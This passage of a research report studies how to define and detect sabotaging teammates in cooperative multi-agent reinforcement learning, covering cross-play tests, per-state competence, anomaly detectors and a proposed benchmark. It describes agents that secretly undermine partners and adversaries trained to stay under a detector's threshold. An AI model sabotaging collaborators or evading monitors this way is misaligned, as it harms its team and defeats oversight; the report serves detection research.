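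| | Dispenser blocker | Counterclockwise partner | Halting chef | Player of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return minimisation** | yes, with a tolerance | yes, with a tolerance | yes, if it stops before the first soup | yes with B, no with A |
| **Strangers-only** | yes, with a tolerance | probably, with a tolerance | yes, if it stops before the first soup | yes |
| **Best response to some partner** | probably not | no | no | yes |
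| **Best response to a full-support partner** | yes | probably not | yes | yes |
| **Competence from the start** | no | no | no | no |
| **Per-state competence** | probably | no | yes | no |

Tests based on low returns barely separate the blocker (1.25 or 2 points) from the counterclockwise partner (4.6 points), because all three scores are far below the value of one soup per game. A cutoff of 3 would classify both partners correctly, but nobody would have chosen it without already knowing which one was the saboteur.

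Per-state competence distinguishes the counterclockwise cook from the blocker by what a different partner could do from the same position. When the two cooks are stuck facing each other, a partner that stepped aside would let both cooks resume work, so the counterclockwise cook is still competent. No partner can serve soup while the blocker stays in front of the dispenser, so the blocker is probably not competent. This is uncertain because the blocker's policy responds to what its partner does, and some move might make it leave. Lauffer and colleagues do not report looking for one.

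The definitions classify the chef the same way whether its trainer wanted safety or regret. If the chef stops after serving six soups, the return is far above the minimum, but the kitchen is just as blocked from then on. Under per-state competence, the chef counts as a saboteur as long as enough of the episode remains to serve more soup.

The player of D is the only teammate that fails the literal best-response test, because C always earns more than D. But when the partner plays A, D earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, so its player passes any competence threshold up to 90%. Checking each state adds nothing, because the game has only one step. Return minimisation counts the player of D as a saboteur only when the partner plays B, because E earns even less than D when the partner plays A.

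Wang and colleagues point out that neither the best-response condition nor per-state competence implies the other. The chef meets only the best-response condition, and the player of D meets only the competence condition.

### False alarms and misses

Counting a definition's errors requires deciding which teammates are saboteurs. Suppose always-S, the grim trigger, the half-effort teammate, the dispenser blocker and the player of D are saboteurs, while always-H, the coin-flipper, the clumsy teammate and the counterclockwise partner are honest. The chef could belong to either group, depending on its training. Always-S is also debatable, since a broken controller could produce the same policy.

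Return minimisation does surprisingly well in the three-action game, where it misses only the half-effort teammate and counts no honest teammate as a saboteur. This is partly luck, because the ego agent happened to open with the move that provokes the grim trigger, and the S action allowed a return lower than an honest mismatch would give. In the kitchen, the tolerance needed to count the blocker as a saboteur may also include the counterclockwise partner. The definition suits its original question of how much damage a compromised teammate can do to one particular team.

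The strangers-only test misses always-S and the half-effort teammate, and it has the same trouble with the counterclockwise partner. It is useful to someone who has just trained a population with adversarial diversity and knows which partner each teammate trained with. They can look for large gaps between self-play and cross-play scores to decide which pairs to inspect, but a gap alone doesn't show whether there is sabotage.

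The literal best-response test flags no honest teammate in either comparison, mainly because it flags almost no one. It misses always-S, the grim trigger, the half-effort teammate and probably the blocker. It is reasonable as a constraint on training, which is how Lauffer and colleagues use it, but passing it is very weak evidence that a teammate is not a saboteur. With a full-support partner, the test misses only the half-effort teammate, but it also flags the clumsy one. This version is best kept for small games with exact policies, where nobody has to choose a tolerance.

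Competence from the start catches only one saboteur on the list, always-S, and at a threshold of one half it also rejects the clumsy teammate. It is still a good first screen for practice partners. Two of the 30 teammates that Wang and colleagues generated for an apple-collecting game ended up doing nothing, and this test would remove them without our having to decide whether idleness is sabotage. Wang and colleagues also added competence from the start to a training objective that maximised regret from the start, and the resulting ego agents closed some of the gap to ROTATE's on four of six tasks.

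Per-state competence misses the half-effort teammate and the player of D. It wrongly flags only the clumsy teammate, and at a threshold of 40% it no longer does. It also counts the original Hanabi cases as sabotage because, as Wang and colleagues note, deliberately playing unplayable cards lowers the best return that any partner could still reach. It seems the most useful of the six definitions for choosing an ego agent's practice partners, since it removes teammates that leave the ego agent nothing to learn and keeps those that just follow another convention. It would work poorly for finding a teammate that holds back a little everywhere.

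## How can each definition be measured when the teammate's policy is available?

An investigator who can run the teammate with any partner and start the task from any state still cannot try every partner, or every policy the teammate might have had instead. They have to search by training new agents. This search can fail, and a failure means different things under different definitions.

### Training a worse teammate

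To measure return minimisation, the investigator first averages the teammate's return over many games with the ego agent. They then freeze the ego agent and train a replacement for the teammate with the sign of the reward reversed. A second replacement, trained with the normal reward, shows how well a good teammate could have done. If the two replacements earn V_min and V_max, the teammate's score is

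(V(π, σ) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min),

which is 0 for the worst possible teammate and 1 for the best.

In the three-action game with an ego agent that always plays T, the replacements should earn −1 and 5. The grim trigger then scores 0, the clumsy teammate 0.05, always-H 0.17 and the coin-flipper 0.58. (The calculations for this game, here and below, are not from any of the papers.)

If training stops short of the true minimum, V_min is too high and the teammate looks more destructive than it is. Wang and colleagues estimate the highest return that any partner can reach with each of their test teammates. That estimate can be too low, so they raise it whenever some partner beats it. The investigator can likewise lower V_min whenever any teammate, including the suspect, produces a lower return than the trained replacement.

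### Swapping partners in mid-episode

To measure self-sabotage, the investigator fills in a cross-play matrix of returns, with a row for each teammate and a column for each partner. A teammate may be sabotaging if its return is high with its own partner and low with all the others.

The partners should come from more than one source. In *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a receiver learns to take a parcel from a partner that trains alongside it. The receivers from two training runs succeeded in 95.0% and 89.5% of handovers with their own partners, and in 96.0% and 79.5% with each other's partners. Both succeeded in only 30.5% of handovers with partners that followed a script, a weakness that a matrix with only the trained partners would barely show.

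The experimenters found the reason for the large cross-play gap by changing one property of the partner at a time, without retraining the receiver. Removing the partner's corrections for position or tilt made no difference, and removing its ability to slow down lowered performance by a few points. The gap came mainly from when the partner started moving. The learned partners nearly always had their hand fully extended between 0.93 and 1.20 seconds after the start, so the receiver had learned to reach out at once. The partner was not sabotaging the receiver, but the cross-play matrix alone could not have shown this.

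A swap in the middle of an episode gives more information:

1. Play the teammate with a stranger up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Replace the stranger with the teammate's training partner and record the return from there on.
3. Do the same in the other order, starting with the training partner and handing over to the stranger.
4. Put a cooperative teammate in the same situations for comparison.

In the three-action game, suppose the stranger opens with T and a partner that always plays H takes over at the second step. The always-H teammate then earns all 4 remaining points, while the conditional teammate plays S and earns −1. If the training partner instead opens with H and then hands over to an ego agent that copies the teammate's last move, the conditional teammate earns 5 in total. It earns −1 when the same ego agent plays from the start and opens with T. The partner's first move must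 therefore be the handshake.

This works less well if the handshake repeats at every step, because the teammate then starts or stops cooperating as soon as its partner changes. A teammate that honestly follows an incompatible convention would do the same.

Partners with memory cause a practical difficulty because a newcomer has no memory of the first half of the episode. Wang and colleagues faced this problem in a version of the apple-collecting game where agents see only part of the grid. They added a separate network, used by all the agents, that estimates the full state from what an agent has seen. It located hidden apples correctly about 42% of the time, compared with 9% for a random model. An investigator cannot add such a network to a finished teammate, but this is unnecessary because the teammate stays in the game throughout and keeps its memory. Only the newcomer has to catch up,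 for example by processing the observations its predecessor received.

### Solving for dominance

In a small game, a linear program can settle whether a teammate is a best response to any partner. Let u(k, j) be the payoff when the teammate takes action k and the partner takes action j, and let a be the action under investigation. The program looks for a mixture of actions, with probabilities xₖ, that beats a by as much as possible whatever the partner does:

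maximise ε, subject to Σₖ xₖ u(k, j) ≥ u(a, j) + ε for every j,

where the xₖ are not negative and add up to 1. The mixture may include a itself, so ε is never below 0. If ε is positive, the mixture strictly dominates a, and a is a best response to nobody.

In the first matrix game from Lauffer and colleagues, an even mixture of C and D beats E by 1.5 against either row, so ε is 1.5. In their game where adversarial diversity selects the bad action D, C beats D by 0.1 against one row and by 1 against the other, so ε is 0.1. (Neither value is in their paper.)

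When ε is 0, the solver can prove the opposite by assigning a weight to each of the partner's actions. These weights describe a partner to whom action a is a best response. For E in the second game, one such partner always plays B.

For the version with a full-support partner, the investigator instead maximises the total amount by which the mixture does better than *a* across all *j*, while requiring it to do at least as well as *a* against every *j*. In a single round of the three-action game, H does as well as S when the partner plays S, better by 2 when the partner plays H, and better by 1 when the partner plays T. The total is positive, so S is weakly dominated even though its ε is 0.

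Listing every deterministic policy is already impossible with five rounds, because three possible actions in each of 341 states give about 10¹⁶³ policies. Game theorists avoid this by using one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions and observations, which requires 1,024 variables per player in this game.

No method comparable to a linear program exists for neural policies. Proving that a policy is dominated requires an alternative that does better with every partner. Proving that it is a best response requires a partner with whom no alternative does better. Either proof has to rule out infinitely many policies, and training only produces examples. A linear program can rule them out because any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Training a network gives no such guarantee because the return is not linear in the network's weights.

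The manipulators from Lauffer and colleagues' method would be good candidates for the partner in the second proof. An investigator who kept a manipulator after training could train a fresh policy with it and check whether that policy earns more with the manipulator than the teammate does. If it does, the teammate is not a best response to this manipulator, though it may still be a best response to another partner. If it doesn't, that doesn't prove the teammate is a best response, because the fresh policy may have learned badly.

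### Restarting from stored states

Per-state competence requires a partner that can take over wherever the ego agent has left off:

1. Play the teammate with the ego agent and store the states that they reach.
2. Train a partner for the teammate in episodes that begin in these states, along with some that begin normally.
3. Collect new states in the same way, restart the task in each of them, and let the trained partner replace the ego agent.
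4. Average the return from each state over many repetitions and compare it with the return required there.
5. Look at the lowest results, not just the average over states.

The teammate's usual partner is a poor choice for this test because it may never have encountered the situations that arise when the teammate plays with unfamiliar partners. Wang and colleagues train ROTATE's best responses partly on "self-play from cross play", meaning games that continue from stored cross-play states. If the environment cannot restart from an arbitrary state, they run cross-play until a random step, switch partners and use only the data from after the switch.

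Competence requires only that some partner can do well with the teammate, so finding one such partner proves it, apart from sampling error. In the three-action game, returns lie between −1 and 5. If 1,000 games from the start average at least 2.74, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the true average return is at least 2.5.

If a partner trained as the best response to a teammate scores badly, either no partner can do well with that teammate or the training failed. Training fell short in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments. A true best response does at least as well with a teammate as the ego agent does, so regret, the difference between their scores, can't be negative. Yet in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where the cooks work in separate halves and share only the pots, the measured regret stayed negative after the eighth round of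 training, meaning that the ego agent did better with those teammates than their supposed best responses did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the ego agent's growing robustness and partly to insufficient training.

They also checked five teammates in Counter Circuit, an Overcooked kitchen where cooks can pass onions over a counter or walk around it. For each teammate, they trained new partners independently, with three random seeds and twice the training budget, and compared the returns with those of the original partner.

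| Training round that produced the teammate | Original partner | Independent partners |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107.2 | 109.0 |
| 6 | 113.4 | 136.8 |
| 7 | 178.4 | 149.3 |
| 12 | 116.1 | 117.5 |
| 18 | 130.3 | 137.3 |

The independent partners earned only 0.9 more on average, and in the apple-collecting game the average difference was about 0.005 out of a maximum of 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original partners do not systematically underestimate the best return. That may be good enough for training, but a competence test judges each teammate separately. With a threshold of 120, the teammate from round 6 would fail with its original partner and pass with the independent ones. With a threshold of 160, the teammate from round 7 would pass with its original partner and fail with the independent ones. Agreement between two partners also does not show that either is close to the best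 possible, since both could have missed the same better strategy.

The investigator should therefore use the highest return that any partner has reached. They can also put a teammate that is known to cooperate into the same states and train a partner for it in the same way. If that partner fails too, the training is probably at fault.

Per-state competence detects only damage that no partner can undo, so it misses a saboteur that stops when given the right signal. Suppose a cook blocks the dish dispenser until its partner gives a particular signal. A specially trained partner may discover the signal, which would show that the cook is competent in that state, even though a stranger would never get past it.

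### Looking for handshakes in ROTATE's teammates

Wang and colleagues tested their own teammates for sabotage in the apple-collecting game and in Counter Circuit. They made each teammate's best response act at random some of the time and measured how quickly the return fell as this noise increased. They expected a teammate with a handshake to show a sharp drop at some noise level. The last two rows of this table are not from their paper and show what would happen in the three-action game if the noise picked H or T at random.

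| Share of random actions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple collecting** | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.368 | 0.131 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 140.6 | 140.4 | 136.0 | 102.3 | 43.2 | 16.3 |
| **Grim trigger** | 5 | 4.11 | 3.34 | 1.60 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| **Always-H** | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

ROTATE's teammates showed no sharp drop as noise increased, but the grim trigger doesn't show one either. More noise makes the partner more likely to set off the threat, so the average falls smoothly. The lack of a sharp drop is therefore weak evidence against such a threat.

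The size of the losses is more convincing evidence that most of these teammates probably don't make threats like the grim trigger's. In the apple-collecting game, partners could act at random half the time and lose almost nothing. In Counter Circuit, acting at random 10% of the time lowered the score by 0.2 points out of 140. If an episode lasts 400 steps, that partner makes about 40 random choices, and a teammate as strict as the grim trigger would have stopped cooperating long before the end. But the figures are averages over all the teammates, so they could hide a few exceptions. A noisy version of the usual partner might also still give a signal that allows for some random actions, such as eventually picking up a plate left in an odd place.

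Wang and colleagues also described play in Counter Circuit with 38 features, such as handoffs, routes and use of resources, and grouped similar teammates together. They found seven conventions:

- one teammate passes onions over the counter;
- another receives them and cooks;
- three specialise in onions but take different routes;
- one does the whole job alone;
- one works mostly alone but sometimes passes an onion.

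They watched a typical example of each and saw no blocking, resource hoarding or prevention of deliveries. But the features and the recordings both come from games between a teammate and its own best response, where even a committed saboteur should behave well.

In the cross-play matrices for the apple-collecting game, excluding two idle teammates, the average return was 0.499 when teammates played with their own partners and 0.427 when they played with the others' partners, so there was little sabotage to find. The gap was much larger in Counter Circuit. Wang and colleagues attributed it to different conventions because their earlier checks had found no sabotage, so this reading depends on how reliable the noise test and the recordings are. A more direct test would restart those kitchens from cross-play states and report the worst returns.

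### Giving sabotage an outlet

An experimenter can build a task where sabotage is easy to see. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) used an arena three units wide in which two particles should meet at any of four landmarks. At each step, both receive a reward of 1 minus the distance between them minus the distance from their midpoint to the nearest landmark. The episode ends if either particle leaves the arena. No convention requires leaving, so Loo and colleagues counted early endings in cross-play as self-sabotage.

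They compared LIPO and CoMeDi with their own method, XPM-Sim. Like the other two, XPM-Sim minimises cross-play returns, but it also trains agents to cooperate in simulated self-play games that start from stored cross-play states, much as in the restart test. Each method produced eight agents, and each agent played with those that came before it.

| | Early endings | Agents that caused them | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
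|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIPO** | 59% | 2 to 8 | 2.12 | −130.65 |
| **CoMeDi** | 9% | 7 and 8 | 30.67 | −114.01 |
| **XPM-Sim** | 1.1% | 7 | 21.50 | −114.50 |

These averages include the first agent, which had no predecessors and counts as zero. Without it, the rates are about 67%, 11% and 1.3%.

The difference between LIPO and the other two is large enough to be believable, although LIPO's agents also did badly in self-play, so they hardly match the description of an agent that cooperates with its own partner and sabotages strangers. The advantage of XPM-Sim over CoMeDi is less certain. Loo and colleagues give no error ranges, and they set CoMeDi's weight on mixed play to 0.25, which was too low to stop all the deliberate bad play in Sarkar and colleagues' experiments with players on a line. CoMeDi's early endings also came only from the last two agents. With four landmarks and eight agents,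 the later agents may have had no new meeting place to discover, which would have left sabotage as one of the few ways to lower the cross-play return.

The arena has another weakness as an outlet, because an agent that wanted the lowest possible return might do better to stay inside. The reward turns negative once the two distances add up to more than 1, and Loo and colleagues mention no penalty for leaving. Two particles that stay far apart inside the arena keep losing points, whereas leaving ends the losses. Some early endings may also come from agents that fled from their partner and overshot the edge. Stepping off the line in Sarkar and colleagues' game is a better outlet because it carries a large penalty, and so is the penalty square that Lauffer and colleagues added to their coin-collecting game.

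Even a well-designed outlet detects only sabotage that uses it. At a mixed-play weight of 0.25, Sarkar and colleagues' players never stepped off the line but still made poor moves to lower the cross-play score. In the arena, an agent that avoided its partner for the whole episode would not count as a saboteur.

Ordinary kitchens have no outlet. Loo and colleagues also trained cooks with a version of their method that learns its own simulator. In Asymmetric Advantages, these cooks served 18.28 dishes in self-play and 0.83 in cross-play. The cross-play score is surprisingly low, since each cook in this kitchen has everything needed to make soup alone. Perhaps both cooks had learned the same half of the job and each was waiting for the other, or one was keeping the other from using the pots. Restarting from those games with a partner trained to do the whole job could help distinguish these explanations.

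An outlet is also more useful for testing a training method than for testing a finished teammate, because the agents in these experiments learned during training what the edge or the penalty square did. If an investigator adds a penalty square to the kitchen after training, a cook that sabotages strangers by blocking the dispenser will probably keep blocking it.

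## Can sabotage be recognised from observed play alone?

An observer who cannot rerun the task or inspect the teammate's network has only a record of what everyone did and what the team earned. The return measures the performance of the whole team. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) studies teams with no compromised member and counts an episode as a failure if its return falls below a threshold, such as two standard deviations below the team's average. These teams still fail sometimes, and the return alone cannot show whether the agents made incompatible choices or one of them played badly.

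Gross and colleagues get a better signal from the agents' own estimates of future return. Agents that share a reward should have roughly the same estimate, so if one agent's is 100 and another's is 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. In most of the configurations tested, starting from states where the estimates differed widely exposed more failures than random or genetic search did. But reading these estimates requires access to the agents' networks, which an outside observer doesn't have.

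### Predicting the next action

Another approach is to learn how a teammate normally acts and watch for departures. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. From the agent's own observations, the network predicts how likely a teammate is to take each possible action next. If pₗ(aₗ) is the predicted probability of the action that the teammate actually took at step l, its normality score after t steps is

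cₜ = (1/t) Σₗ log( pₗ(aₗ) / maxₐ pₗ(a) ).

The score is 0 if the teammate always takes the action the network predicts as most likely, and it falls as the actions become less likely. Dividing by the highest probability makes an unlikely action count for less when no action had a high probability. The average can also cover only a recent window of steps. The agent raises an alarm as soon as the score drops below a set threshold.

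Kazari and colleagues tested this in two StarCraft II battles, a game where three agents hunt a prey, and a grid where five agents collect food. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked episode looks more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Against a compromised teammate that minimised the team's return, the AUC was 1 in both battles, 0.980 in the hunt and 0.979 in the food game. When the attacker distorted the teammate's observations instead, the lowest AUC was 0.873, in the food game. In the larger battle, which lasts up to 150 steps, both attacks took fewer than 10 steps to detect on average, with almost no false alarms.

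This detector needs a list of possible actions, which a robot with continuous motor controls doesn't have. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore predict a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For an action a with d dimensions, the score is

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

If the prediction is right, z has mean −d/2 and variance d/2 at every step, whatever the situation. The detector can then use CUSUM, a standard rule for noticing that an average has shifted. With m for the mean and s for the standard deviation, it keeps two running sums:

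c⁺ₜ = max(0, c⁺ₜ₋₁ + (zₜ − m)/s − w)

c⁻ₜ = max(0, c⁻ₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/s − w)

The allowance w keeps small deviations from adding up. The rule raises an alarm when either sum passes its threshold, so it also flags a teammate whose actions stay suspiciously close to the prediction.

The table gives the team's average reward under each attack in four simulated tasks, with the AUC in brackets. The altered-actions attacker shifts each normal action slightly in a harmful direction.

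| | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| **Return minimiser** | −107.6 (0.996) | 64.9 (0.993) | 26.7 (0.995) | 83.1 (0.999) |
| **Random actions** | −75.6 (0.995) | 68.1 (0.843) | 30.4 (0.677) | 202.1 (0.997) |
| **Altered actions** | −42.7 (0.674) | 90.4 (0.653) | 34.7 (0.884) | 215.1 (0.581) |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. That seems too generous to the detector. In World Comm, random actions reduced the team's reward by 19%, about two thirds of the return minimiser's damage, yet the AUC was only 0.677. In Pistonball, random actions lowered reward by 12% and were almost perfectly detectable. The score measures how unusual the actions are, which often but not always corresponds to harm.

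An attacker that knows about the detector can exploit this. In both papers, Kazari and colleagues trained adversaries to lower the team's return while keeping their scores near normal. Staying hidden usually meant doing less damage, but in the 2023 food game one such adversary did as much damage as the plain return minimiser, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for them to judge each other, or because the task requires such precise cooperation that a small change ruins it.

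### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from either detector shows that a teammate has departed from its expected behaviour, but does not necessarily show sabotage, as the three-action game illustrates. (The calculations for this game, here and below, are not from any of the papers.) Suppose the team's convention is to play H, and the detector always assigns probabilities of 90% to H, 8% to T and 2% to S. An honest newcomer that always plays T scores log(0.08/0.9), or about −2.42. When the ego agent opens with T, the grim trigger plays H and then S, so its average score over the two steps is about −1.90. The newcomer's score is lower, so any threshold that flags the grim trigger also flags the newcomer.

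A faulty teammate can behave as strangely as a saboteur. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) gives three reasons why a teammate might not carry out its assigned action: it may malfunction, someone may have compromised it, or it may deviate on purpose. The paper's learner never identifies which agents are compromised. Such a learner may be enough for protecting the team's return, but not for deciding whether to accuse a teammate.

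The alarm may also point to the wrong agent. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) forced one agent in a team to take its worst action and looked for the source of the failure. In one episode with five agents, the attack on agent 3 began at step 5, but the first alarm came at step 7 from agent 1, which was only reacting to what had happened around it.

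Shefin and colleagues first look for an agent whose policy has become unusually sensitive to small changes in its observations. They then use the networks that estimate returns to trace the disturbance to its source. The method identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the task and the training algorithm. When the first step had picked an agent further down the chain, the second step corrected the mistake in 40.1% to 70.8% of cases. Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure has a single source. Their method also needs the agents' networks, so it is of little use to an observer who has only the recorded play.

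Teammates trained with adversarial diversity pose a further problem because their sabotage is part of their normal policy. If the detector's examples of normal play include games with strangers, it will learn to treat the sabotage as normal. If they include only self-play, it may flag the sabotage, but it may also flag an honest teammate who is responding to a stranger's unfamiliar moves.

### Comparing explanations

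Instead of asking only whether a teammate is unusual, an observer can compare several explanations for what it does. A common approach in ad hoc teamwork is to keep a list of possible teammate types, each with its own policy, and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(type | play) ∝ P(type) · Πₜ π_type(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that has happened before step t. The ego agent can then choose a response to the most likely type, or to the whole mixture.

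Suppose the observer initially assigns 90% probability to always-H, 9% to the clumsy teammate that plays S by accident 20% of the time, and 1% to the grim trigger. The teammate then plays H five times with a partner that always plays H. The probability of the grim trigger rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, because always-H would have played the same way.

Now suppose the partner opens with T, and the teammate plays H and then S. This rules out always-H. The clumsy teammate produces this sequence 16% of the time and the grim trigger always does, so the probability of the grim trigger is

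0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09 × 0.16) ≈ 41%.

An accident is still the more likely explanation, even though the observer has seen what the grim trigger would do. If the same thing happens in a second episode, the probability that the teammate is playing the grim trigger rises to 81%, and a third raises it to 96%. Repetition helps because accidents would not keep following the partner's mistakes.

The answer depends heavily on the observer's list. If the observer had left out the grim trigger, the same evidence would have made them certain that the teammate was clumsy. The observer could likewise mistake an honest teammate whose convention is not on the list for the saboteur it most resembles.

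### When the policies are the same

Two teammates with identical policies, such as the half-effort teammate and the coin-flipper, or the two robot chefs, cannot be told apart however much play is observed. Both are equally likely to take each observed action, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Any other detector flags both equally often, so its AUC on such a pair is exactly 0.5.

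Looking inside the network might help. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that compares the internal activations of language-model agents with a prototype of normal activations. Two networks could produce the same actions through different internal computations, so such a detector might distinguish them even if their play is identical. But a difference in activations would only show a departure from what is normal. The observer would need examples of networks with known objectives to learn which differences indicate sabotage, and it is unclear whether the same differences would indicate it in another network.

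### Changing the partner

A teammate that sabotages only unfamiliar partners shows no sign of sabotage when it plays with its usual partner, so the observer has to pair it with others or wait for someone else to do so.

How many games this takes depends on how often the partners set off the sabotage. If this happens with probability q in each episode, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent episodes is

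1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The patient saboteur plays S only after its partner has opened with T three times in a row. A partner that chooses H or T at random does this in one episode out of eight, so 23 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing the sabotage. A partner that follows the H convention and slips at 1% of steps does it once in a million episodes, so the observer would need about three million episodes for the same chance. An observer may therefore learn more from a few games with a partner that often breaks the convention than from many games with a competent one.

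The strangers should differ in several ways, such as their conventions, skill and training method, because the observer doesn't know what the teammate treats as a signal. An honest teammate should play with the same strangers for comparison, in case nobody could work with them.

Even with good partners, observed play alone may not be enough to tell whether the team could have recovered from a bad situation, because the record contains only what this partner did next. Finding out requires restarting play from stored states, which is no longer passive observation.

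### A proposed benchmark

The tests of the 2023 and 2025 detectors compared attackers with normal play by the same team. That is a reasonable test of whether a detector can identify a compromised agent, but it includes few of the honest teammates most likely to be falsely accused. The following design is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

The first step is to train teammates under known objectives, which supply the labels. The saboteurs would include return minimisers, teammates from adversarial diversity without safeguards, regret maximisers, and half-effort teammates. The honest group would consist mainly of difficult cases:

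- weak teammates, taken from early in ordinary training;
- faulty teammates, which sometimes act at random or get stuck;
- teammates that stop for safety when a partner comes too close;
- competent teammates from other training methods, with unfamiliar conventions.

Where possible, each saboteur should have an honest counterpart that earns a similar return with the same partners. Otherwise, a detector could succeed using the score alone. The benchmark should also include at least one pair of agents with identical policies and different objectives. If a detector appears to separate that pair, information from something other than play has probably leaked into the data.

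A teammate may not learn the sabotage that its objective rewards, so it also needs a second set of labels, one for each behavioural definition, from tests that use its policy. A single accuracy figure would hide how a detector's results depend on the choice of label. For example, a detector that does not flag the half-effort teammate is wrong if the label is the trainer's aim, but right if the label is per-state competence at a threshold of one half.

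The detector is then given recorded play, first with familiar partners only and then with unfamiliar ones as well. Comparing the two results shows how much varying the partners helps. One sabotage objective is kept out of the training data and used only in the final test. For example, a detector could be trained on return minimisers and adversarial diversity, then tested on regret maximisers. Repeating the test with each objective left out in turn would show whether the detector generalises or has only memorised particular attacks.

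Detectors like the two from Kazari and colleagues learn only from normal play, so leaving a form of sabotage out of training does not make their task harder. The test should instead leave out an honest convention. All episodes from one teammate also need to stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the detector can learn to recognise individual teammates.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, reports the false-alarm rate when a detector catches 95% of anomalies, separately for nine kinds of anomaly. One detector's average rate was 38.4%, but its rates for individual kinds ranged from 0% to 94.5%. A sabotage benchmark should likewise report false alarms separately for each type of honest teammate, since an average could hide the fact that a detector flags almost every honest teammate with an unfamiliar convention as a saboteur.

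The baselines should include random guessing and a rule that looks only at returns. In *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, four methods did not do significantly better than random guessing on any of the four measures. One of them, BlindGuard, was designed specifically for multi-agent systems.

### How much play, and how many false accusations

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a teammate's average return is 2.0 rather than the 2.5 of an honest comparison teammate. Assume that returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1.5. The observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The usual approximation for the number of episodes per teammate is

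n = 2 · 1.5² · (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.5² ≈ 111.3,

so each teammate needs about 112 episodes. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Halving the difference to 0.25 quadruples the requirement to about 446. A saboteur that holds back only slightly can therefore stay hidden for a long time, and a significant result would still not show why its return was low.

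Those 112 episodes are evidence about one teammate with one set of partners. To compare two training objectives, the observer needs many separately trained teammates, because more episodes with the same one don't measure how much training runs differ. The observer should also fix the number of episodes in advance, because checking after every episode and stopping at the first significant result would push the false-alarm rate well above 5%.

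Another problem is that when saboteurs are rare, most accusations can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. If 100 of 10,000 teammates are saboteurs, a detector that catches 90% of saboteurs and falsely accuses 5% of honest teammates would accuse 90 saboteurs and 495 honest teammates. Only about 15% of its accusations would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

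*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a real example of how test data can conceal this. In its experiments with language-model agents, between 97% and 99% of flags were correct, but 87% of the runs were failures to begin with. The paper warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms. If failures made up 1% of runs and the detector's error rates stayed the same, those figures imply that only about 5% to 13% of flags would be correct. (This estimate is not from the paper.)

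It also matters whether the 5% applies to each teammate or each episode. An honest teammate with a 5% chance of setting off an alarm in each episode has a 99.7% chance of setting off at least one in 112 episodes, if the alarms are independent. Accusing anyone after a single alarm would then mean accusing nearly every honest teammate.

Requiring a second alarm helps if false alarms are random. If the second test is independent and has the same error rates, 81 saboteurs and about 25 honest teammates would set off both alarms, so about 77% of accusations would be correct. But an honest teammate with an unfamiliar convention will probably set off the second alarm for the same reason as the first. The second test should therefore use different partners, including some that follow the suspect's convention.
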